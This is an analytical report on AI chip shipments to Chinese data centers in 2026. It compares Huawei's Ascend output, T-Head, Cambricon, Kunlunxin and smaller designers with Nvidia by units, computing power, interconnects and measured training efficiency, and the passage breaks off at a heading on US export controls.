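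Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million dies for 2026 is enough for at most 800,000 chips with two dies each, about half of Epoch AI's 1.5 million. If the 572,000 chips IDC counted for the first half were all 910Cs or 950s, they would contain more than 1.1 million dies, leaving fewer than 500,000 for the rest of the year. Huawei must have raised its plan, used dies from earlier years or shipped some simpler chips. IDC might also count Huawei's smaller Ascend 310 inference chips, which do not need HBM.

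Production and shipments can also differ, because a company can sell chips it made earlier or keep new ones in stock. Large stocks of finished Ascends seem unlikely in 2026. Huawei admitted in September that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Stored dies and memory matter more, because they allow Huawei to ship more chips in a half-year than its suppliers' current output would support.

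Supply estimates show how many chips Huawei could have shipped, but not who bought them or whether they are running. They also cannot settle Huawei's dispute with IDC over first place. Huawei would have had to ship more than 678,000 chips, IDC's figure for Nvidia, to lead in the first half. Epoch AI's estimate for the year averages 750,000 per half-year, so Huawei's claim to have overtaken Nvidia is possible, although Huawei probably made less than half of the year's chips by June.

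### The second half of 2026 and later chips

To reach 1.5 million chips in 2026, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, or 62% more than in the first. Huawei expects to reach that total, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Epoch AI. Much of the increase would have to come from the 950DT, which depends on HBM from CXMT's new lines. Epoch AI assumes that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished Ascend, so lines that CXMT opens late in 2026 will add chips only in 2027.

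Huawei has brought forward its next chips. In September 2025 it planned to release the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028 (Caixin Global, 2025). A year later it moved the 960DT up three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, and promised annual upgrades through 2029 (Ma, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, 2026). The 960's prefill version should follow in the third quarter of 2027, and Huawei says each 960 chip will be about twice as powerful as its predecessor (Открытые системы, *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов*, 2026).

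Releasing new models faster could reduce the number of chips Huawei makes. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 with the same N+3 process as the 950, so most of the extra performance would have to come from larger dies or more of them in each package. If a 960 needs four dies of the 950's size, the 5,000 wafers a month in the example would yield about 750,000 chips a year instead of 1.5 million. Huawei's share of chips shipped could then fall even if the total computing power it ships stays the same.

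## Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei

Chinese companies other than Huawei shipped about 680,000 AI accelerators to data centers in China in the first half of 2026, roughly as many as Nvidia. This figure is calculated from IDC's totals and assumes that AMD kept up its 2025 pace. T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon supplied a little over half of these accelerators, and smaller companies supplied the rest.

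The table compares each of the four with half of its 2025 total. Asterisks mark calculated figures.

| | T-Head | Cambricon | Kunlunxin | Hygon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units, first half of 2026 | 133,000 | 90,000–100,000* | 70,000–90,000* | 50,000–70,000* |
| Compared with half of 2025* | Level | 55–72% higher | 21–55% higher | 20–69% higher |
| Main AI chips | Zhenwu series | Siyuan series | P800 | DCU series |
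| IDC's class | Non-GPU | Non-GPU | Non-GPU | Probably GPU |
| Owner | Alibaba | Public shareholders | Baidu (58%) | Public shareholders |
| Main customers | Alibaba Cloud | Internet and financial companies | Baidu | Server makers |

Less is publicly known about who manufactures the chips. Cambricon and Hygon are on the US Entity List, which makes SMIC the most likely manufacturer of their current chips. Samsung announced in 2019 that it would make Baidu's first Kunlun chip, but that doesn't establish who makes the P800. It is also unclear who makes T-Head's chips.

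### T-Head and Alibaba Cloud

Alibaba formed T-Head in 2018 by merging its research institute's chip team with C-Sky Microsystems, a chip designer it had bought, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong* (2026). T-Head also designs server processors and chips for storage and networking.

Alibaba calls T-Head's AI chips GPUs, 虎嗅网 reports, but IDC classes T-Head as a maker of non-GPU accelerators. If IDC had counted T-Head's chips as GPUs, GPUs would still have led in the first half of 2026, by about 1.12 million to 883,000.

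Alibaba's delivery figures also suggest that T-Head shipped more chips than IDC counted. Alibaba said T-Head had delivered 470,000 chips in total by February 2026 and 560,000 by April. Even if the additional 90,000 took three months to deliver, T-Head would deliver 180,000 in six months at that pace, about a third more than IDC's 133,000. IDC counted only 398,000 for 2025 and the first half of 2026 combined, so if its counts are right, T-Head must have delivered at least 162,000 of the 560,000 before 2025.

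The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation. The first announcement covered T-Head's "GPU chips" and the second its Zhenwu series, so the two may cover different products. Deliveries may have been unusually high that spring, or Alibaba may have installed some chips outside mainland China. Alibaba had a reason to choose flattering figures because it was preparing T-Head for a stock market listing, but IDC could also have missed chips that stayed within the Alibaba group.

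Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in March that outside customers used more than 60% of the T-Head chips in Alibaba Cloud. By August the chips had more than 650 such customers. Those named in January include the power company State Grid, the carmaker XPeng and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But most outside customers rent computing power or pay to use a model, and Alibaba Cloud owns the hardware, so T-Head seems to sell mainly to its parent company.

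Wu also put T-Head's annualized revenue at about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion). Since the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba has reported T-Head and its cloud business as one segment, so outsiders can't see how much of that revenue came from within the group.

T-Head's prospectus should show this. T-Head filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing on September 11, and the exchange has agreed to the spin-off. The listing still requires the listing committee's approval and a completed filing with China's securities regulator (钛媒体, *阿里巴巴：拟分拆平头哥赴港独立上市，已于9月11日秘密递交上市申请*, 2026). *消息称阿里平头哥计划明年赴港IPO* (杨, 2026) cites a Reuters report that T-Head planned to raise $2 billion to $3 billion in 2027.

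Alibaba has also put its own money into T-Head, tripling the chip unit's capital in June 2026 with the first injection in more than three years, according to Cao (2026) in *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet*. But its spending on data centers is straining its cash. In the quarter to June, Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 75% to 67.7 billion yuan, and its free cash flow was negative 44.7 billion yuan.

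T-Head's newest chip, the Zhenwu V900, came out in September, too late for IDC's count. It has three times the computing performance of its predecessor, according to TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026).

### Cambricon's revenue and growing stock

Cambricon is the easiest of the four to check against IDC's count, because it publishes quarterly accounts and sells almost only data-center AI products. Those products brought in 99.98% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to FintecDaily's *存货82亿、现金流降66%，寒武纪在赌产能* (2026).

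Cambricon's (寒武纪) unaudited *2026年第三季度报告* (2026) reports revenue of 9.53 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) for the first nine months, about twice as much as a year earlier, and net profit of 3.71 billion yuan. Subtracting the third quarter leaves revenue of 6.0 billion yuan for January to June. Dividing that by IDC's count of 90,000 to 100,000 units gives 60,000 to 67,000 yuan ($9,000 to $10,000) per accelerator. A card alone may have sold for less, because some of the revenue could come from complete systems.

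Cambricon's inventory of chips and materials has grown much faster than its sales. The table combines figures from FintecDaily, 李's *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%* (2026), and 凤凰网's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026).

| Billion yuan | Start of 2026 | End of June | End of September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 4.94 | 8.25 | 11.67 |
| Advance payments to suppliers | 0.75 | 2.9 | 3.04 |
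| Notes payable (written promises to pay) | 0.35 | – | 4.97 |
| Advance payments from customers | Under 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Cambricon's gross margin was 55%, so the products it sold in the first half cost it about 2.7 billion yuan. Its inventory in September was worth more than four times that amount. If that inventory were all finished accelerators, it would contain roughly 400,000 of them.

Much of Cambricon's inventory is probably wafers, memory and unfinished chips, which would fit a company buying whatever it can while supplies are scarce. 凤凰网 interprets the purchases as an effort to lock in suppliers' capacity. Cambricon may also have plenty of one component but be waiting for another, as Huawei was when it had more dies than memory.

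A less favorable explanation is that Cambricon has bought more than its customers will take. In July, *昆仑芯为何需要一场「带货式」IPO？* (降噪NoNoise, 2026) cited a jump in customers' advance payments as a sign of strong demand. Those payments reached 396 million yuan at the end of March but fell to 188 million by June and 141 million by September. The drop is only a weak sign of trouble, because revenue was still rising and large customers may have stopped paying in advance.

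The purchases have also used up cash. Cambricon made a profit of 1.40 billion yuan in the third quarter, but its operations used 84 million yuan more cash than they brought in. If the inventory becomes outdated before Cambricon can sell it, the company will have to write some of it off, as Nvidia did with the H20.

ByteDance, one of Cambricon's large customers, is designing its own AI chip, which 降噪NoNoise sees as a risk to Cambricon's future shipments. IDC's count of cards does not separate sales by customer, so it would not show whether Cambricon depends on a few large buyers.

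### Kunlunxin's dependence on Baidu

IDC counted about 116,000 accelerators each for Kunlunxin and Cambricon in 2025, but Cambricon had higher revenue. It took in 4.6 billion yuan in the first nine months of the year. 降噪NoNoise reports that investment banks estimated Kunlunxin's full-year revenue at 3.5 billion yuan.

The estimate works out to about 30,000 yuan per Kunlunxin accelerator, half of what Cambricon earned per accelerator in the first half of 2026. Kunlunxin's cards may be cheaper to make, or Baidu may pay less than an outside buyer would. The bank figures are also rough. In December 2025, DoNews reported that Kunlunxin's 2025 revenue was "more than 2 billion" yuan, which could put the average as low as about 17,000 yuan. The banks expected revenue of 6.6 billion yuan for 2026.

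An investment bank estimated that about 40% of Kunlunxin's 2025 revenue came from outside its parent, Baidu. Baidu has named China Merchants Bank, China Southern Power Grid, the carmaker Geely and the phone maker vivo as outside customers. Kunlunxin also won an order worth about a billion yuan from China Mobile. Since 2025 it has delivered several clusters of at least 10,000 P800 chips, according to TMTPost. Baidu executives warned in August 2026 that supply could remain tight in the short term.

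On January 1, 2026, Kunlunxin applied confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, and in May it began preparing for one in Shanghai as well. In June, The Information reported that it was aiming for a valuation of about $50 billion, more than the $36 billion market value of its parent, Baidu, at the time. Some investors had been told to buy chips worth three to seven times their share subscription, according to *消息称百度旗下昆仑芯瞄准 500 亿美元估值，计划赴港 IPO* (杨, 2026). One of The Information's sources said Tencent was already a customer.

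Such terms would make Kunlunxin's order book a poor measure of demand, because some buyers would be paying for access to the shares. They are also hard to take literally, because subscriptions of just $500 million would require $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion of chip orders, while Kunlunxin's expected revenue for all of 2026 is about $1 billion. An investor told 降噪NoNoise that the idea had come up only in talks with investors, with no deadline or binding amount.

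### Hygon and the smaller listed companies

Hygon sells general-purpose server processors as well as AI accelerators, so its total revenue is a much poorer guide to its AI business than Cambricon's is. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 rose 58% to 14.96 billion yuan, and its profit rose 45% to 2.85 billion. About 9.1 billion of the revenue came in the first half. If Hygon's revenue per accelerator matched Cambricon's, 60,000 accelerators would have brought in about 3.8 billion yuan, or two-fifths of its first-half revenue. Hygon is probably a smaller supplier of AI chips than Cambricon, despite its higher total revenue.

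IDC's forecast implies 37% more accelerators in the second half of the year than in the first. In the third quarter, Cambricon's revenue was 18% higher than its quarterly average for the first half, and Hygon's was 29% higher. Both increases are below 37%, but shipments may pick up in the fourth quarter, and revenue may not grow at the same rate as units. To meet one broker's full-year forecast, Cambricon would need about 6.7 billion yuan of revenue in the fourth quarter, almost twice as much as in the third.

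Five smaller designers have gone public since late 2025. According to 虎嗅网, Moore Threads, MetaX and Enflame are listed on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, and Biren and Iluvatar CoreX are listed in Hong Kong.

| Company | Products | IDC count for 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | GPUs for graphics and AI | Not listed separately | 50,000–100,000 |
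| MetaX | GPUs | 66,000 | Probably under 50,000 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | GPUs for AI | 49,000 | Probably under 50,000 |
| Biren | GPUs for AI | Not listed separately | Probably under 50,000 |
| Enflame | Non-GPU accelerators | Not listed separately | Probably under 50,000 |

The 2025 numbers come from the Tom's Hardware table that appears to reproduce IDC's count. The "under 50,000" entries are inferences from Southern Metropolis Daily, which put only Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Hygon and Moore Threads in its 50,000-to-100,000 range.

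Moore Threads has probably grown the most. It has no separate figure in the 2025 table, where the lowest is Iluvatar's 49,000, so it presumably shipped fewer than that in all of 2025. It shipped at least 50,000 in the first half of 2026.

MetaX has the best documented turnaround. Before publishing its full accounts, the company forecast revenue of 2.5 billion to 3.1 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, at least double the amount a year earlier. It also forecast a profit of 587 million to 717 million yuan, after a loss of 346 million.

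### Which 11 suppliers IDC tracks

No public account of IDC's report lists the 11 Chinese suppliers. Eight are fairly safe guesses because they appear in accounts of IDC's 2025 or 2026 figures: Huawei, T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX and Iluvatar. Enflame and Biren are likely candidates for two of the other three.

The two suppliers that did not grow are also unidentified, but they must be among T-Head, Iluvatar and the three unidentified companies if the other six all shipped more units. Of those six, Huawei's shipments rose sharply, and Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon each shipped more than half of their 2025 total. Moore Threads probably shipped more than it had in all of 2025, and MetaX's revenue at least doubled.

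T-Head shipped 133,000 units in the first half of 2026, almost exactly half of its 2025 total, so its shipments may have fallen from a year earlier. For that to be true, it must have shipped slightly more than half of its 2025 chips in the first half of that year. That would be unusual, since Chinese suppliers as a group shipped far more in the second half, and a small company is more likely to be an exception to that pattern.

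### The unnamed 19%

Subtracting Nvidia, Huawei and the other four named companies from the total for the first half of 2026 leaves 365,000 to 415,000 accelerators, or about 19% of the market. The same subtraction for all of 2025 leaves about 408,000, or 10%. The remaining companies' combined volume therefore rose by roughly 180,000 accelerators from the 2025 half-year average, slightly more than Huawei's increase of 166,000 on the same basis.

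Huawei accounted for only about two-fifths of the increase in units from suppliers other than Nvidia between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. This contradicts 虎嗅网's view that Huawei has taken most of the growth from replacing foreign chips.

The table uses IDC's totals by chip type to divide the remainder roughly. It assumes that Hygon's accelerators count as GPUs. All the figures except Moore Threads' are calculations.

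| Part of the remainder | Units |
|---|---|
| **GPUs** | **243,000–263,000** |
| AMD, at its 2025 pace | 80,000 |
| Moore Threads | 50,000–100,000 |
| MetaX, at its 2025 pace or faster | 33,000–50,000 |
| Iluvatar, at its 2025 pace | 25,000 |
| Biren and others | Up to 75,000 |
| **Non-GPU accelerators** | **121,000–151,000** |

AMD's figure is the least certain of those for the named companies. Its main chip for China has needed a US license since April 2025, and much of its 2025 total could date from before then. If AMD shipped almost nothing in the first half of 2026, smaller Chinese companies must have supplied most of the missing 80,000 GPUs.

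The non-GPU remainder is harder to explain. Enflame is the only well-known Chinese candidate, and if no company in this group shipped 50,000 units, at least three must have shared the 121,000 or more. The others could be internet companies' in-house designs or small firms that IDC doesn't track individually. The remainder may also be smaller than this estimate. If the doubtful 95% share that 劉 reports for the four largest non-GPU suppliers is correct, Enflame could have supplied nearly all of the rest.

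### Supply, software and customers

These companies compete with Huawei and with one another for SMIC's advanced capacity and for memory. Money from a stock market listing helps a company pay suppliers in advance, but if SMIC's output is fixed, more wafers for one designer means fewer for another. Some of the smaller makers' growth may therefore have reduced Huawei's output.

These chipmakers use separate software, which makes it harder for customers to switch between them. AI programs rely on libraries of routines tuned to a particular chip, so code written for Nvidia's CUDA software does not automatically run well on a Cambricon or T-Head card. A buyer that changes supplier has to adapt its models, check that they give the same results and retrain its engineers. A company that uses cards from several Chinese designers may have to repeat this work for each one.

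Chip designers try to reduce the cost by doing some of the work themselves. Cambricon had its software ready for DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, two Chinese language models, on the day each came out, FintecDaily reports. T-Head made its software, T-Head SAIL, open source in July 2026, long after Nvidia and Huawei began building developer communities. An AI developer told 虎嗅网 that buyers also consider who will fix problems. That puts a supplier with 50,000 cards in use at a disadvantage, because fewer customers have found and reported its faults.

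A chipmaker owned by a large cloud company has a ready first customer. Alibaba has used T-Head's Zhenwu chips to train and run its Qwen models, which gave T-Head steady orders and a way to find faults. Alibaba can also tune the chip, cloud service and model together, which matters more as buyers judge whole clusters instead of single cards. Cambricon and Hygon have no parent with a large cloud business, but they may appeal to companies that compete with Alibaba or Baidu and don't want to depend on a rival's chips.

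TrendForce forecasts that independent Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, will hold 56% of China's AI server market in 2026, up from 46% in 2025, and that internet companies' own designs will hold 23%, up from 20%, Deng reports. In IDC's count for the first half, T-Head and Kunlunxin together had about 11% of accelerators. TrendForce's figure for in-house designs may be higher because it includes chips from other internet companies or measures the market differently. The independents gain more share than in-house designs in TrendForce's forecast, so in-house chips have not yet taken the market from them. They will face more difficulty if ByteDance starts using its own chip on a large scale, because Cambricon would lose orders while both companies compete for the same wafers.

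## How much computing power the shipments represent

The accelerators Huawei supplied to Chinese data centers in the first half of 2026 probably had a higher combined arithmetic speed than Nvidia's, even though IDC counted fewer of them (572,000, against 678,000 from Nvidia). Most of Nvidia's were probably workstation or gaming cards, which are weaker than Huawei's chips. The two companies were roughly level in total memory bandwidth, and Nvidia could come out ahead if its shipments included a fairly small number of high-end chips.

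### Specifications of the main chips

The table gives speeds for 16-bit numbers, a format all these chips support, and leaves out the extra speed that makers advertise for sparse data. Asterisks mark calculated figures.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780* | 128 GB | 3,200 GB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR, on the Atlas 350 card | 425* | 112 GB | 1,400 GB/s |
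| Huawei Ascend 950DT, in the Atlas 950 cabinet | 486* | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s |
| T-Head Zhenwu M890 | 600 | 144 GB | – |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 288 GB | 8,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 | Under 300* | 84 GB | 1,398 GB/s |

The 950DT figures come from Huawei's product sheet for a cabinet of 64 chips. The B300's speed comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a training run on a lower-power version of the chip. The 910C's speed follows from Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's 2026 output will equal 880,000 H100s. Cambricon is missing because the specifications of its current Siyuan chips are poorly documented.

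Stan describes the RTX Pro 5500 as export-compliant, so its score under the US rules must be below 4,800, which is equivalent to 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. TechRadar reports that it has the same 680 AI cores as the RTX 5090, so Nvidia presumably limits their speed.

Huawei advertises the Atlas 350 at 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations per second and says it is 2.87 times as fast as the H20. Tom's Hardware says nobody can verify this comparison because the H20 has no native 4-bit mode, but Huawei almost certainly compared 16-bit speeds. Its specifications for an eight-chip 950DT server list the same 4-bit speed per chip and a 16-bit speed of 425 trillion operations per second per chip, which is 2.87 times the H20's 148 trillion.

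At 16 bits, the 950PR is little more than half as fast as the older 910C, so Huawei's shipments grew more in units than in computing power. If the 910B, which has one die and half the memory stacks, has half the 910C's speed and memory bandwidth, SemiAnalysis's product mix for 2025 averages about 706 trillion operations per second per chip. The likely mix for early 2026 averages about 554 trillion. Huawei shipped 41% more chips in the first half of 2026 than in an average half of 2025, but their combined arithmetic speed was only about 11% higher and their combined memory bandwidth was flat.

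The reported speed of T-Head's M890 is less certain. Wccftech describes its 600 trillion operations per second as comparable to Nvidia's A100 and three times the H20, but that is nearly twice the A100's 312 trillion and four times the H20's speed. If the figure includes the bonus for sparse data, the real speed is about 300 trillion, but a comparison with an earlier T-Head chip suggests that it doesn't. The M890 is three times as fast as the Zhenwu 810E, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*, so the 810E would run at about 200 trillion if the 600 trillion figure is right. That fits Caixin Global (2026), which places the 810E between the H20 and the A800, a chip as fast as the A100.

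### Shares weighted by computing power

The comparison below gives total arithmetic speed and total memory bandwidth in H100-equivalents. One H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has a memory bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second.

The Huawei figure assumes 364,000 950PRs and 208,000 910Cs, the same proportions as in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Together, these chips equal about 320,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and 351,000 in memory bandwidth.

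The mix of products in Nvidia's shipments is unknown, so the table shows three possible mixes. Every workstation card is assumed to be just within the US limits, with 300 trillion operations per second and the RTX Pro 6000D's bandwidth of about 1,400 gigabytes per second. All the figures are calculations.

| Assumed mix of Nvidia's 678,000 units | Nvidia's arithmetic, in H100-equivalents | Huawei's arithmetic per 100 of Nvidia's | Nvidia's bandwidth, in H100-equivalents | Huawei's bandwidth per 100 of Nvidia's |
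|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% workstation cards, 10% H20s | 195,000 | 164 | 336,000 | 104 |
| 80% H20s, 20% workstation cards | 122,000 | 262 | 704,000 | 50 |
| 70% workstation cards, 20% H200s, 10% B300s | 434,000 | 74 | 555,000 | 63 |

In units, Huawei shipped 84 for every 100 from Nvidia.

The first mix fits Nvidia's accounts best. Under that mix, Huawei's chips have clearly more total arithmetic throughput than Nvidia's, but their 4% lead in memory bandwidth is too small to mean much. If the workstation cards were RTX 5090s, which have faster memory, Huawei's total bandwidth would be 86% of Nvidia's.

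The second mix gives the largest gaps between the two companies. Huawei's capacity would be more than twice Nvidia's for prefill but half Nvidia's for decode, because the H20 has fast memory but is very slow at arithmetic. Nvidia's trouble selling H20s makes this mix unlikely.

Nvidia leads on both measures in the third mix, but that mix would require about 203,000 H200s and B300s. Licensed deliveries were far too small to supply that many, and Grunewald and Fist's median smuggling estimate for 2024 works out to only 70,000 chips in six months. Nvidia would need only about 165,000 H200s or 58,000 B300s to lead in arithmetic if workstation cards made up the rest of its shipments. Smuggling at the 2024 pace could therefore put Nvidia ahead in arithmetic if nearly all the smuggled chips were B300s and IDC counted them.

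Xu Zhijun's claim that Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in China is therefore more plausible if the measure is total arithmetic speed rather than units shipped. Using the 950PR's headline speed instead of the Atlas 350's would raise Huawei's total by another 9%.

At the 810E's estimated speed, T-Head's 133,000 units have the computing power of about 27,000 H100s. That is 8% of Huawei's total, although T-Head shipped 23% as many units as Huawei. The M890 came out on May 20, too late to have raised T-Head's total much.

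Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents worldwide in 2026, or an average of 11.5 million per half-year. In the first mix, Nvidia's and Huawei's combined shipments to China total less than 5% of that half-year average.

### Why specifications mislead

Chipmakers advertise speeds in the number format that makes their product look fastest. NVIDIA advertises 4,000 trillion AI operations per second for the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, the full-speed counterpart of the cards it designed for China. That figure is for 4-bit numbers and includes a speedup that applies only to sparse data. Without that speedup, the card performs 2,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and about 500 trillion at 16 bits, an eighth of the advertised figure.

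The same chip can also run at different speeds in different products. Huawei announced the 950DT with a speed of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but the figures in its product sheets work out to 919 trillion per chip in the liquid-cooled cabinet and 804 trillion in the eight-chip server.

A chip's useful output does not rise in proportion to its arithmetic speed. The 950PR has 2.87 times the H20's arithmetic speed but only about a third of its memory bandwidth. According to a Chinese report relayed by TrendForce, it generates images and other media up to 60% faster than the H20.

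Software can matter more than any of these differences. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which a rack of Nvidia GB300s produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another, at a similar speed for each user. Huawei's software platform, CANN, is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so Ascend chips probably fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's do.

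The Ascend 950 should be easier to program. Its hardware supports the style of programming that CUDA uses, and it can fetch memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512, as Lockwood notes in *Ascend 910*. A chip that must fetch 512 bytes at a time wastes three-quarters of its bandwidth when a program needs only 128 bytes from each of many scattered places.

The comparison also depends on price. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar and the same bandwidth per dollar. But smuggled B300s seem to have cost about $350,000 in China in October 2026. At that price, the 950DT would provide about 2.6 times as many 4-bit operations and nearly nine times as much bandwidth per dollar.

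### How Huawei links its chips

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them over fast links. The table compares systems in which every chip can use the maker's fastest network. Asterisks mark calculated figures.

| System | Chips | Link speed per chip, one way | Quadrillions of 16-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 400 GB/s | 300* |
| Huawei Atlas 950, largest announced size | 8,192 | 1,000 GB/s | 3,980* |
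| T-Head M890 system | 64 | 400 GB/s* | 38* |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 900 GB/s | 180 |

T-Head's figure assumes that the 800 gigabytes per second reported by Yicai Global counts both directions.

CloudMatrix has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack, but about 1.7 times the arithmetic speed and 2.4 times the memory. Its network lets all 384 chips send data at full speed at once. The Atlas 950 groups 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a pod of 1,024 chips and eight pods in the full system. Each chip can send 1,000 gigabytes per second into the network, but the chips can't all send at full speed at once, because data for a distant chip must pass through shared links that other traffic may be using. Huawei's current product sheet covers systems of up to 1,024 chips, an eighth of the announced maximum.

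This design particularly suits mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips leaves each chip with fewer to store and read. The chips then exchange many small messages, so the number of messages a link can handle matters more than its capacity. A program that constantly moves large blocks of data between distant chips would gain much less from the Atlas 950.

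The additional chips and optical links also use more electricity. Huawei rates the 64-chip cabinet at about 100 kilowatts, or 3.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent of arithmetic. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server uses at most 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.3 per chip. Huawei's 2026 system therefore needs about 2.5 times as much power for the same arithmetic as an Nvidia server from 2022. Both systems provide about 2.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth per kilowatt, so Huawei's energy disadvantage should be much smaller in decode than in training.

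A full system of 8,192 chips would need 128 cabinets and 12.8 megawatts, not counting cooling or separate network equipment. H100 servers with the same arithmetic throughput would need about 5.1 megawatts. The RTX Pro 5500 is also inefficient. The card alone draws up to 600 watts for less than a third of an H100's throughput, or about 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

More chips also mean more failures. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a training job on 8,192 chips would lose one about every five hours. About 1,800 B300s could do as much arithmetic and would lose one a day. Each failure can stop the whole job, because the chips work in step. Restarts slow training even on Nvidia's hardware. In the Beam training run, the chips reached 21% of their peak speed once the job was running steadily, but the slow period after each restart lowered the average to 18%.

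### Measured training performance

Engineers measure how well a training run uses its chips by comparing the arithmetic that the model requires with the most the hardware could do:

share of peak = 6 × active parameters × tokens per second ÷ (chips × peak speed per chip)

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. The factor of six covers the operations needed to process a token and then update the parameters.

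Huawei has published two large training runs on its Ascend chips. In one, described in *Pangu Ultra* (2025), its Pangu Team used 8,192 chips to train a 135-billion-parameter model on 13.2 trillion tokens, which took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The team had to change the model's design to eliminate loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in error during training. In Huawei's own evaluation, the model beat Meta's Llama 405B and was competitive with DeepSeek-R1.

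The second run trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reached 30.0% of their peak speed, according to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). Huawei simulated many model designs and chose one that suited the hardware, so an outside lab using its own design might not reach 30%.

Each B300 in the Beam run did at least twice as much useful arithmetic as each chip in the Ascend run, even though the B300s ran at 21% of their peak and the Ascends at 30%. For a B300, 21% of peak is about 470 trillion operations per second. For a 910C, 30% of peak is about 234 trillion, and for a single-die Ascend it is half that.

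Even the percentages are not strictly comparable, because papers count operations differently. The Beam figure leaves out the core of the attention calculation, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. This has little effect on the Beam figure because that part was only about 2% of the total. But it was 26.5% of the arithmetic in a 130-million-parameter model that *ForgeTrain* (2026) tested on Ascend, where leaving it out would lower a result of 30% to 22%.

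The best-known failure was at DeepSeek, which tried to train its R2 model on Ascend. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. That failure and Huawei's successes suggest that Ascend can train large models, but only with expertise that even a strong outside lab lacked.

Less evidence is available for other domestic chips. TechNode (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud has deployed the Zhenwu 810E in clusters of 10,000 cards and tuned it for training and running Qwen. Cluster size does not show how well the cards train a large model together, because they may be running thousands of separate small jobs.

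### Which models use which hardware

The strongest evidence for a model's hardware is a technical report from its developer that gives the number and type of chips. Most other evidence comes from company statements and press reports.

| Model | Training hardware | Hardware for running it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra | 8,192 Ascend chips | – | Developer's paper |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE | About 6,000 Ascend chips | – | Developer's paper |
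| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | – | Developer's paper |
| DeepSeek's planned R2 | Ascend at first, then Nvidia | – | Account by Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V4 and Zhipu's GLM-5 | – | Cambricon chips can run both | Press report of Cambricon's software support |
| Alibaba's Qwen models | T-Head chips for some training, and data centers in Southeast Asia | T-Head chips, among others | Company statements and press reports |
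| ByteDance's models | Data centers in Southeast Asia | – | Press report |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Possibly Nvidia chips rented abroad | – | Press report linking it to a US review of rentals |

Cambricon's support for DeepSeek-V4 doesn't show which chips DeepSeek uses to serve its own users. Similarly, Alibaba could truthfully say it trained Qwen models on T-Head chips even if it used them only for small versions or for the final adjustments to a large one.

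### Whether Nvidia still leads in frontier training

Nvidia "still rules frontier training", according to the headline of Li's July 2026 DIGITIMES article. The claim is probably right about the hardware leading Chinese labs prefer. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia after trying Ascend, and Alibaba and ByteDance have gone abroad to train new models. Epoch AI finds that Chinese labs now use more domestic chips but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them. Both documented Ascend runs in the table are Huawei's own and date from the first half of 2025.

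Software and the risk of a failed run are more likely obstacles to training large models on Huawei chips than a shortage of chips, though supply may play a part. The estimated 208,000 910Cs from the first half of 2026 would fill 25 clusters of about 8,000 chips, the size of the one that trained Pangu Ultra. Some have gone to inference or to buyers with no plans to train a large model, but a lab with Beijing's support could probably get 8,000.

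Nvidia's lead in training depends mostly on chips that Chinese companies bought in earlier years, rent abroad or obtain illegally, rather than on its recent shipments to mainland China. Workstation cards are poorly suited to training large models, and Nvidia's licensed deliveries of H20s and H200s were tiny by comparison. Huawei therefore probably shipped more chips suitable for large-scale training to Chinese data centers in the first half of 2026 than Nvidia officially did. A technical report from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot describing a complete training run for a frontier model on domestic chips would be much better evidence against Nvidia's lead than further growth in Huawei's shipments.

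## What caused the shift, and whether US controls worked

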